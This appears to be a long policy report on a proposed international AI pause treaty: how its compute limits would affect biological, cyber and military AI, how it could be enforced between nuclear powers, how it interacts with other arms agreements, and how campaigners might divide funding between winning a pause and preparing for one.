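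Some predictions could help both defenders and attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that during the covid pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. An attacker might also want to predict immune escape. But turning a design into a pathogen takes much more work, and nobody has shown how much these tools would help someone who lacks laboratory skill.

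General-purpose models are making biological tools easier to use. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tests how well these models operate protein-design software, and suggests that leading models can lower the barrier for users by finding information, choosing a tool and running it. If a treaty froze general-purpose models, people would therefore still have assistants that could probably operate many of the biological tools invented afterwards.

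### Why they need so little computing power

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. For the models with training compute estimates, the range is 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The largest biological training runs use about a hundredth as much compute as those for leading general-purpose models, and the smallest take less than a day on one modern chip.

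One reason is that a narrow model has less to learn. A chatbot has to learn law, history and programming, while a protein model has to learn only the patterns in proteins. Another is that useful data are scarce. DeepMind had about 170,000 known protein shapes for AlphaFold 2, whereas a large language model may train on 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI concludes that progress in biological AI depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute.

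Ali Madani, who runs the protein-design company Profluent, told Fortune (2025) that companies are not close to exhausting the available protein data. This is compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion. Sequences are plentiful because machines read DNA cheaply, but finding out what a protein does still takes experiments. A moratorium that limits computing power would therefore slow biological AI less than it would slow chatbots.

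### The MIRI draft as a test case

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is the most detailed attempt to set out such limits. It would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and get approval before starting, and inspectors could monitor them. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using models that existed before the treaty, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's team would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

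The draft also defines which clusters of AI chips governments must move into monitored buildings. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, unmonitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory might own.

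Chips rarely sustain their peak speed in training. At half of it, 16 H100s perform

16 × 989 trillion × 0.5 = 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second.

They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 15 days and 10^24 in about four years. Scher and colleagues give half those times, because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. The draft counts every 8-bit operation in full, so a developer who switched to 8-bit numbers would reach the limit sooner but would not be allowed any more operations.

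The next table shows what would happen if someone wanted to retrain a well-known biological model after the treaty began. The compute figures for the largest Evo 2, ESM3, xTrimo and Evo 1 come from Brixi and colleagues. The figure for Biohub's ESMC comes from its model card, copied in AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*. NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design* states that ESM3 took about 25 times as much compute as ESM-2, which puts ESM-2 near 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The figures for the smaller Evo 2 models assume six operations per parameter per token. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, which at full speed could have performed at most 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP in that time.

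| Model | Field | Training compute (FLOP) | Training it again under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Genomes | 2.25 × 10^24 | Banned without an exemption |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Banned without an exemption |
| xTrimo, largest version | Proteins | 6.0 × 10^23 | Watched |
| ESMC, 6 billion parameters | Proteins | 2.4 × 10^23 | Watched |
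| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | Genomes | 1.0 × 10^23 | Watched |
| ESM-2 | Proteins | About 4 × 10^22 | Watched |
| Evo 1 | Genomes | 1.3 × 10^22 | Watched |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein shapes | Below 7.5 × 10^21 | Legal without notice |
| Evo 2, 1 billion parameters | Genomes | 6 × 10^21 | Legal without notice |

Most biological AI would therefore remain legal to build, with the larger models supervised and only the very largest banned. ESM3 is so close to the limit that whether it is banned could depend on rounding. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, gives its compute as 10^24, which would be just legal.

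The ban would affect more biological models as they grew. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, the compute used to train the largest specialised protein tools, such as AlphaFold, has grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, a kind of tool that needs 10^22 FLOP at the start of a treaty would come under the ban in about six years. The growth rate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 7.4 times a year.

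Under the draft, inspectors could miss training runs for the watched models, a weakness that matters more in biology than elsewhere. A laboratory with 16 unmonitored H100s could train a model the size of Evo 1 in under three weeks, ESM-2 in about two months and ESMC in just under a year. Not reporting the run would break the treaty, but no inspectors would be there to see it. Scher and colleagues accept unmonitored training on this scale because general-purpose models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless. That reason is weaker for biology, where 10^22 FLOP is enough to train something close to a leading model of a few years ago.

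### Exemptions, and what medicine would lose

The draft allows exemptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing if the head of the treaty's technical body judges them safe. An exempted training run could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and a smaller one could get a presumption of approval. The draft is unclear on whether an exemption could also lift the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of older models. Research on narrow applications, including drug discovery, would be "permitted and encouraged".

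Which narrow AI can be trained under a moratorium depends heavily on who can refuse exemptions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, required two thirds of a fifteen-member council to approve an exemption. It also let a monitored run go ahead if the agency had not replied within 30 days, though the agency could extend the deadline. The later version lets the United States and China each veto an exemption, and inspectors from both countries must be present and approve each monitored run in writing. An American company would therefore need China's consent to train a large vaccine model, and vice versa. Either government might refuse for commercial reasons or in retaliation over an unrelated dispute.

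In a pandemic, even a review likely to end in approval could take too long. A 30-day review would take up nearly a third of the 100 days in which vaccine planners hope to produce a new vaccine. Governments could avoid this delay by agreeing in advance which laboratories may train which kinds of model once an outbreak begins.

Monitored runs would also be limited to approved techniques. Evo 2 has a new architecture that processes very long sequences up to three times faster than the design behind most chatbots. A treaty body might hesitate to approve such an architecture, since a method that speeds up the processing of long DNA sequences might do the same for text. Companies would also have to show inspectors their training data, which may include patients' records or trade secrets. The draft requires supervised access and bars inspectors from taking data away, but some firms would still prefer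 to stay below 10^22.

The direct loss to medicine from the 10^24 limit looks small so far. Training ESMC took less than a quarter of that compute, and in its model card Biohub describes its own structure-prediction model, which is built on ESMC, as state of the art. Many researchers also adapt existing models instead of training new ones. Epoch AI's survey found 253 adapted models, 58 of them based on ESM-2. Nearly all of this work could continue under the limit.

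Medicine would lose more from the halt to general-purpose AI, which might otherwise become much better at reading the literature, planning experiments and analysing results. The draft also bans research on more efficient AI chips, so the price of computing would fall more slowly for everyone. Someone who expects general-purpose AI to cure many diseases within ten years will think a medical exemption makes up for little of this loss.

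### How other proposals draw the line

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also sets the ban at 10^24 FLOP, but its ban covers possessing and using a model as well as training one. Everyone who had downloaded the largest Evo 2 model would have to delete it. Regulation would begin at 10^21 FLOP, which would probably include AlphaFold 2. The proposal has no medical exemption. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, which, read literally, would leave out most modern training because that training uses numbers with fewer bits. MIRI's counting rule is therefore better.

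Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, takes a much more permissive approach to narrow AI in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He wants to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, while encouraging tools that lack that combination. He proposes capping training compute at 10^27 FLOP and also limiting how fast a system may run. The largest Evo 2 model used less than a four-hundredth of that training limit. Every biological model in the table would be legal under his proposal, so protection against the dangerous ones would depend entirely on other rules.

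The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public firmly supports building it. A genome model is plainly not superintelligence, so the ban would not cover it. This makes the statement easy to support, but it sets no numerical threshold, so an inspector could not use it to decide whether a particular training run may start.

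MIRI's definition of superintelligence would not include a genome model either, because the definition requires an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. However, the draft assumes that any unauthorised run above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A laboratory that trained a successor to Evo 2 without permission would therefore be in the same legal position as a secret project to build a general-purpose AI, even if it trained the model only on DNA. A treaty could fix this by setting a lesser penalty for training narrow models without authorisation.

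### Ways to limit dangerous biological tools

None of these proposals is mainly about biological weapons. A government worried about biological weapons could leave narrow tools alone, set a lower compute limit for biology, restrict dangerous data, control who uses the tools, or control the step from a design to physical DNA.

Exempting biological AI tools from a moratorium would not hold back medicine. But a halt to general-purpose AI would free thousands of skilled researchers and many chips, and biology is an obvious place for both to go. With the exemption, a data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could perform the largest Evo 2 training run in about 13 hours. Scarce data would limit some of this growth, though money and talent could also go into producing more data.

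Developers are doing little to safeguard the tools themselves. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2 percent of the models in its survey. The figure was 95 percent for leading general-purpose language models and 1.4 percent for the rest. Only 2.5 percent of all the models had a documented risk assessment. The survey includes tools for designing ordinary drugs, so many of the unprotected models are probably harmless, and these figures don't show how many dangerous models lack protection. Epoch AI also did not test whether the safeguards work.

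A lower compute limit has a precedent. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that a 2023 White House order required developers to report on their safety measures if they used more than 10^23 operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences. The limit for other models was a thousand times higher. The biological limit would have covered the largest models in the table but missed ESM-2, on which many others are built. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A limit low enough to catch every small model trained on pathogens would apply to ordinary university computers and to thousands of harmless projects. Compute is a reasonable proxy for the power of a general-purpose model, but in biology the training data are probably a better guide to the danger.

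Developers can leave dangerous data out of a model's training. Brixi and colleagues excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training data. As they intended, the model was then useless for predicting how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses, and its attempts to write such proteins were effectively random. This also means it cannot help a vaccine designer with those viruses. The protection is fragile because Evo 2's weights are public, and anyone with the right data could train the missing knowledge back in. A small training run of this kind would need far less than 10^22 FLOP, so the MIRI draft would allow it without notice.

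A data restriction works better if it starts before the data are published. The genomes of many pathogens have been public for years, and no treaty can make them secret again. But researchers have yet to do most of the experiments that would show which changes make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Governments that fund such work could keep the results in a secure archive and let approved vaccine teams train models there. This would slow everyone else's research, and officials would have to decide which results are dangerous before anyone fully understands them.

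Controlling access means running a model on the developer's computers and checking who uses it. EvolutionaryScale offered the larger versions of ESM3 this way and published only a small one. Only 3.8 percent of the models in Epoch AI's survey are restricted to such a service. Evo 2's developers released everything, including the training code and data, arguing that openness lets other scientists check and improve the model. Within a year of its release, users had downloaded it more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face. Access controls would therefore have to apply to future models. They would put scientists in poorer countries at a disadvantage if American and Chinese officials decided who qualifies.

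Screening DNA orders protects against designs from any model, including those already downloaded. But in 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past suppliers' screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Suppliers will have to keep updating it throughout a long delay.

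| Choice | Cost to medicine | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the tools alone | None | Tools improve for decades with few safeguards |
| Lower compute limit | Reports or delays for large models | Small specialised models stay below it |
| Restrict dangerous data | Weaker models for vaccine work outside approved teams | Old data are public, and further training can restore what developers left out |
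| Control access | Slower and less equal research | Cannot reach copies that people already have |
| Guard DNA orders | Small delays and some expense | New designs or home-made DNA escape screening |

DNA screening hinders medicine least, so governments should adopt it whatever they decide about the rest. After that, controlling the most dangerous new data and restricting access to models trained on them look more useful than a special compute limit. A treaty against superintelligence could then let models trained only on biological sequences and structures exceed 10^24 FLOP, as long as inspectors, who can easily tell DNA from English, confirm what the data are. Models that combine biological data with large amounts of text or computer code should stay under the general limit, because a developer could otherwise train a new chatbot and call it a medical tool.

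Many countries would need to adopt such rules, because a university anywhere could train a small biological AI tool. An agreement between the United States and China would cover a large share of the work, since they produce most of the models in Epoch AI's survey. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 biological AI tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

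### Cyber and military AI

The strongest AI for hacking is mostly general-purpose. Anthropic's Mythos is good at finding security flaws largely because it is good at programming, so a ban on larger general models would also limit new hacking systems. But it would not stop people from training older models further. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights are public, uses about 5 billion parameters for each token. Under the MIRI draft, someone could train it on roughly 300 billion more tokens of code and attack techniques without reaching 10^22 FLOP. A lower limit would restrict more of this training, but it would also stop companies from training models to find and repair flaws in their own software. A cyberattack needs no physical material, so no supplier could check orders as DNA suppliers can. Governments would have to rely on repairing software faster and controlling access to the best models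 that are still private.

Military AI that recognises targets or steers a drone can be small enough to run on the drone, so its training would usually fall far below the MIRI limits. The draft would still require inspection of large military data centres, with less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, but it would not stop an army from using small models trained there. Governments that want to limit armed drones would need rules on the weapons and on who may order an attack, because inspectors would learn almost nothing about either by counting training operations.

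## Enforcing a pause between nuclear powers, and its effects on other agreements

Suppose that in 2035, eight years into the forty-year treaty, an American satellite photographs new power lines running into a mountain in western China that also holds nuclear missiles. A defector claims that engineers have installed 50,000 undeclared AI chips inside, but Beijing insists that the site is a military communications centre. China may be a year away from superintelligence if the defector is right, but if he is wrong, the United States is about to accuse a nuclear power falsely. The two countries' roles could equally be reversed.

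### From suspicion to military action

Under the MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, Washington would first ask Beijing for an explanation. Beijing would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. Asking is the safest step, but American satellites and aircraft would be watching the mountain closely by then, and Chinese commanders might think they were looking for missiles to destroy.

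If the answer did not satisfy the United States, it could request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. China would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and foreign officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the treaty's Executive Council must approve the inspection unanimously, and its only members at first are the United States and China, so China could block an inspection of the mountain. MIRI modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does not let the inspected country refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no government has ever requested a challenge inspection under that convention.

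If China refused an inspection, it would look guilty even if it only wanted to hide its missiles. Agreeing could also be dangerous. Generals who expected inspectors to report the missiles' position might move the missiles out of the mountain first, which would look like preparation for war on American satellite pictures.

The United States could then restrict trade, freeze assets and refuse visas without other countries' approval. An appeal to the UN Security Council would fail, because China has a veto. Sanctions usually take years to change a government's behaviour, and a secret project might need only one year. They can also make an opponent desperate. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off most of its oil, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. A sanctioned China might expel the treaty's inspectors or stop answering the hotline.

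Article XII of the draft permits "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm called Stuxnet to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges, and Iran did not go to war in response. However, chips inside a mountain might share electricity or communications with nuclear missiles. If an attack on the chips also cut off the missile crews, their commanders might mistake it for the first stage of a nuclear attack.

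Bombing would be the most dangerous step. The draft allows it only as a last resort, rules out conquest and regime change, and requires the attacker to announce what it is attacking and when it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action or treat it as a provocation. A government under attack would be unlikely to keep that promise. If China were the target, its radar crews could not tell whether the incoming missiles carried nuclear warheads. Bombing the chips might also destroy some of China's nuclear missiles, so Beijing might fire the others before it lost them.

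The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include Stuxnet, the Israeli and American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Soviet officials considered attacking China's young nuclear force in 1969 but decided against it. Attacks on nuclear-armed countries do not always lead to nuclear war, however. India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases in May 2025 and stopped after four days. There are too few such cases to reliably estimate the probability that an attack would lead to nuclear war.

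The Executive Council would review any attack afterwards, so neither of the two leading powers could veto one in advance. The Council decides unanimously, so either power could veto an inspection or a judgement. The United States, for example, could block a finding against itself.

### What inspectors could find out

Better evidence would make each of these steps safer. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres, because so few factories make the chips. If 50,000 chips were in the mountain, the records should show them missing from somewhere else, unless China had hidden them before the records began.

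Inspectors could install cameras as soon as they had counted the chips. Future chips could also help prove their location by answering signals from several servers. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer, so the chips would need protection against tampering.

Inspectors who know where a chip is still need a way to check what it is doing. Data centres could log their work, and inspectors could repeat parts of it on computers that both countries trust. A simpler method, which would not require inspectors to read anyone's code, is to limit the flow of data between groups of chips. In one design, the chips in each group of 128 have fast connections to each other but a slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry answers to users, but not the much larger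 amounts of data needed to train a big model across many groups.

Research is harder to check. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers had worked out about half the ideas in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using fewer than eight H100 chips. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, though, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips. It would also need people, and only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills. Scher lists 28 ways to check on research, such as interviewing these people and placing permanent auditors in laboratories, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. If AI systems take over most AI research before a treaty begins, far fewer people will know about a secret project, and interviews will reveal less.

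Scher also suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families. The US financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. But rewards tempt people to lie. An Iraqi who sought asylum in Germany invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used it to justify invading Iraq in 2003. The claims of the defector in the 2035 example would need checking too.

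### Comparing a strike with no strike

A small calculation can show what a decision to bomb the mountain would depend on. Let p be the probability that the site holds a project that will produce superintelligence unless someone stops it, and a the probability that this superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe. A strike stops the project with probability s and starts a full-scale nuclear war with probability w. Such a war is existential with probability e. The existential risk is then

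without a strike: p × a

with a strike: (1 − s) × p × a + w × e.

This example uses invented values of 10 percent for p, 20 percent for a, 50 percent for s and 10 percent for w. The value of e, about 2 percent, comes from Ord's estimates. The death counts in the table are based on the assumption that an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people and a nuclear war would kill five billion.

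| | No strike | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from the secret project | 2 percent | 1 percent |
| Existential risk from nuclear war | 0 | 0.2 percent |
| Total existential risk | 2 percent | 1.2 percent |
| Deaths, on average | 160 million | 580 million |

Someone who cares only about existential risk would prefer the strike even if the chance of nuclear war were 40 percent, but someone who judges it by the number of deaths would reject it unless that chance were below 1.6 percent.

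But the table assumes that the treaty is equally likely to survive whether or not the US bombs China. Bombing could make the treaty more likely to collapse, and after a collapse both countries might race to build superintelligence, with the same 20 percent risk. If the strike raised the chance of collapse by just 4 percentage points, that would cancel its advantage on existential risk. This threshold hardly changes if AI is far more dangerous, because a race would then be more dangerous too. If *a* is 95 percent, the threshold is 4.8 points.

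Leaving the site alone could also destroy the treaty. MIRI warns that countries may abandon it and join the race if they are unsure whether they can stop a secret project. The case for a strike therefore depends mainly on which choice is more likely to preserve the treaty, and bombing one of its two leading members seems unlikely to do that.

### MIRI's case for controlling chips

MIRI hopes the threat of force will make force unnecessary. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the consequences openly strengthens deterrence and lets the treaty limit how countries use Article XII. This is reasonable, since countries would consider attacking a dangerous project whether or not a treaty mentioned it. But stating the consequences does not help much if the accused country has done nothing wrong and cannot prove it.

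The stronger reply concerns countries outside the treaty. MIRI proposes that a coalition use the narrow supply chain to keep advanced chips from them. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make the best chips. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out, and members would prevent them from renting computing power abroad. Countries that joined would get access to supervised data centres and help with the cost of monitoring, while those that stayed out would face bans on selling their AI services.

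Russia, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons but few advanced chips, so the coalition could hold them back mostly by refusing to sell to them, without bombing them. This approach would work much less well on the United States and China, which have the most chips and would be running the coalition.

The number of chips left in use also affects how quickly a crisis would develop. Scher and colleagues considered having a treaty decommission existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give sanctions and diplomacy time to work. The researchers chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using AI, but a country with 50,000 hidden chips could force its rivals to decide within months how to respond. Governments that fear a nuclear crisis more than the loss of AI services may prefer to dismantle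 more chips and factories.

### How the agreements could affect each other

Even if nobody cheated, an AI treaty could strengthen or weaken nuclear and biological agreements, and vice versa. These effects are called spillovers.

AI and nuclear inspectors could share methods. A device that confirms what a chip is doing without revealing the model has much in common with one that confirms a warhead is real without revealing its design, so progress on either might help with the other. But if someone learned to defeat a seal or camera used in both kinds of inspection, both would become less reliable. An AI inspectorate might also hire experienced people away from nuclear and chemical inspections.

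Working together regularly on inspections may build trust. Chinese and American officials who meet at data centres every month will know whom to call when a missile test or an outbreak alarms them. But if the inspections turn into constant arguments about access, the officials may trust each other less than if they had never met.

Governments can also trade concessions across subjects. The United States might accept limits on missile defence in return for Chinese consent to AI inspections, which could give each side something it wants more than what it gives up. But a government keen on one agreement may overlook violations of another. In the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and kept sending aid while Pakistan developed nuclear weapons. An American president who needed Russian support for an AI treaty might likewise stop asking about Russia's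 suspected biological weapons.

An AI pause treaty would compete with other agreements for a small number of diplomats and for leaders' attention. The office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention has had only three or four permanent staff, so losing one person matters. But public alarm about AI might also bring in new money and recruits, and some of those recruits could later work on biological or nuclear risks.

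By exposing secrets, inspections can reassure a rival that a suspicious building is harmless, but they can also show it what to attack. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. The UN replaced that inspectorate the same year, and Iraq kept the new one out until 2002. If the United States or China used AI inspections to spy, the other might also refuse visits to its nuclear sites, which Washington is now seeking from Beijing.

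One dispute can damage several agreements. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled or suspended talks on subjects ranging from military safety at sea to climate change. The same risk could discourage cheating, since a government that valued the nuclear hotline might hesitate to break an AI treaty if it expected to lose the hotline too.

### What earlier treaties suggest

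The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is the most encouraging case. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and five years later they completed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though Washington and Moscow were supporting opposite sides in the Vietnam War. Trust from the 1963 treaty probably helped, but both superpowers also had other reasons to stop more countries, especially West Germany, from getting the bomb.

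The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because the negotiators could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. Both countries carried out more tests after the ban than before it, and diplomats took until 1996 to finish a treaty banning all tests. An AI treaty limited to data centres that satellites can see might similarly push research into small laboratories.

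The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when governments leave verification for later. Britain proposed handling biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which made agreement possible by 1972, two decades before the chemical treaty. But the biological treaty had no inspectors who might have exposed the secret Soviet programme. In 2001, after six years of talks on adding inspections, the United States rejected the resulting draft, partly because it feared exposing commercial and defence secrets. The gradual approach that MIRI suggests could run into the same problem, because it begins with pledges and voluntary disclosure and only later adds limits that inspectors can verify. Its early stages include joint tests of inspection methods, and these should have firm dates.

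President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the United States never ratified the treaty. It was already in trouble in the Senate, so the invasion may have been only the final setback. Both governments still broadly observed the limits until 1986, and their 1972 treaty on missile defence remained in force.

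More recent talks have been easier to break off, and both China and the United States have given up talks on nuclear weapons to protest about something else. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that China and the United States met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, after which China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States had ended its strategic talks with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine.

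Evidence also suggests that linking subjects helps governments reach agreement. The political scientist Paul Poast compared successful and failed negotiations over European alliances between 1860 and 1945, and found that offers of trade concessions made success substantially more likely. In a second study, small countries between rivals were invaded less often if their alliances included trade provisions. The countries studied were mostly seeking allies, whereas an AI treaty would bind rivals. These findings are therefore better evidence for offering concessions during negotiations than for making one arms treaty depend on another.

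### US-China talks in late 2026

American and Chinese officials already discuss AI alongside trade. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes exchanges on AI during economic consultations in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that a few days later the White House announced the new dialogue on superintelligence, which was to meet by November. If a trade dispute ended the economic consultations, the AI talks might suffer as well.

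After the Shenzhen summit, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with their understanding on military decisions. They also have not settled which military operations are "major" enough for the understanding to apply.

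Competition over chips continued throughout the talks. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The talks continued, which is mildly encouraging, but China had not yet made any concessions it could withdraw in protest.

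The US and China mostly discuss nuclear weapons separately, in the three-way dialogue with Russia. Trump called limits on arsenals "a very hard thing" to negotiate (The Straits Times, *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*). China has traditionally demanded that the US and Russia, which have larger arsenals, make deep cuts first. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi did not repeat this demand in his summit statement, which may mean China is slightly more open to negotiating.

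The two subjects overlap where AI might help control nuclear weapons. Khaama Press' *Trump to Discuss Nuclear Arms Cuts With Putin and Xi* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the three countries had explored an agreement on this before the summit, but they announced none. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Turning that statement into a written rule would be a modest next step, useful whether or not governments ever pause AI.

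Officials have not mentioned biological weapons in describing either set of talks. If both governments agreed, they could still use the planned AI incident-reporting channel to warn each other that someone had used a model to design a pathogen.

### Designing agreements that survive a dispute

Governments could negotiate several subjects together and then sign separate treaties. They could still trade concessions across subjects, and a violation of one treaty would give nobody a legal excuse to suspend the others. The history of New START supports this approach. When Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, it continued to give notice of missile launches under a separate agreement from 1988.

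Separate treaties are also vulnerable to criticism for what they leave out. Trump left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran partly because it did not cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region. An AI treaty that left out Chinese missiles or American chip controls would draw the same complaint. Parallel talks on those subjects might address this complaint, as long as the AI treaty did not depend on their success.

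The most useful change to MIRI's draft would be to let each side make some inspections without the other's consent. The draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, and the United States and China could each have the right to demand five of these, with no veto. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year on similar terms, and because they were routine, a visit did not amount to an accusation. Inspectors at a military site could follow rules like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which let the host cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the treaty.

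Countries should also keep AI chips away from nuclear forces. If the treaty banned large clusters of them in or near missile bases and command centres, inspectors would have less reason to enter those places, and an attack on a data centre would look less like the start of a nuclear war.

Inspections also need protection from sanctions. When the United States tried to resume New START inspections in August 2022, Russia refused, complaining that Western visa and flight restrictions kept its own inspectors from travelling. An AI treaty could exempt inspectors' visas, flights and payments from future sanctions, and ban the use of their findings for purposes outside the treaty. It could also require inspections to continue during unrelated disputes, when each government would most need to know what the other was building.

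## Dividing effort between winning a pause and preparing for one

A campaigner with $10 million could spend it on lobbying for a treaty like MIRI's or on respirators, emergency food and crisis hotlines for the decades after governments sign one. Spending all of it on just one of these may lead to a forty-year treaty that nobody has prepared for, or to no treaty at all.

### Years of exposure

A planner can work through the choice in four steps.

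1. Assign probabilities to a long delay and to no delay, counting stalls as well as moratoriums.
2. Estimate how many years of background risk people would face in each case.
3. Estimate how much a given effort would lower the hazard rate, and multiply by those years.
4. Ask how much of that benefit would disappear if the effort started only once a delay was under way.

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of five more years before transformative AI and a 20 percent chance of forty. If its arrival ends the other risks, as the basic timing model assumes, the expected exposure is

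0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 4 + 8 = 12 years.

The forty-year case is a quarter as likely as the other but lasts eight times as long, so it accounts for 8 of the 12 expected years. Two thirds of the value of a lasting cut in nuclear or biological hazard therefore comes from the case with a delay. For example, the nuclear experts' estimates imply that a secure crisis network already in place would cut the 0.26 percent annual risk of a war that kills 10 million people by a quarter, or about 0.065 percentage points. Over the 12 expected years, that adds up to about 0.8 points, of which about 0.5 come from the delay.

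### What an early start gains

This overstates the case for starting everything now, because some work could wait until a delay is under way. For example, a vaccine programme might take ten years to build, and a funder could start it today or wait ten years to be sure that AI is delayed. In the forty-year case, starting today delivers the vaccines ten years sooner, which is worth two expected years of protection if that case has a 20 percent chance. If AI arrives in five years, starting today gains nothing, because the programme is still unfinished.

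The next table compares other defences in the same way. It assumes that a ban on mirror bacteria works only if governments agree on it before anyone invests in the technology, and that the danger is ten years away.

| Work | Time to build | Gain if AI arrives in 5 years | Gain if AI takes 40 years | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators | 2 years | 3 years | 10 years | 4.4 years |
| Detection by sequencing | 4 years | 1 year | 10 years | 2.8 years |
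| Vaccines for every virus family | 10 years | None | 10 years | 2 years |
| Ban on mirror bacteria | 3 years | None | 30 years | 6 years |

Respirators do well because they also help if AI arrives soon, and the ban does well because waiting would lose the chance to get it. A planner still has to multiply each gain by the reduction in risk and compare the result with the cost. The gains from starting early shrink if a delay becomes obvious sooner. If governments signed a treaty in the third year, a funder who had waited until then would have lost only three years of vaccines, worth 0.6 expected years.

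Slow work can be worth starting even if it may come too late. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so he estimates that a book needing five years to have an effect keeps 80 percent of its expected value. With the odds in the example here, the book would keep only 20 percent.

### When the conclusion reverses

The two-thirds figure depends heavily on the probability of a delay.

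| Chance that AI takes 40 years | Expected exposure | Share from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 6.8 years | 30 percent |
| 11 percent | 8.9 years | 50 percent |
| 20 percent | 12 years | 67 percent |
| 50 percent | 22.5 years | 89 percent |

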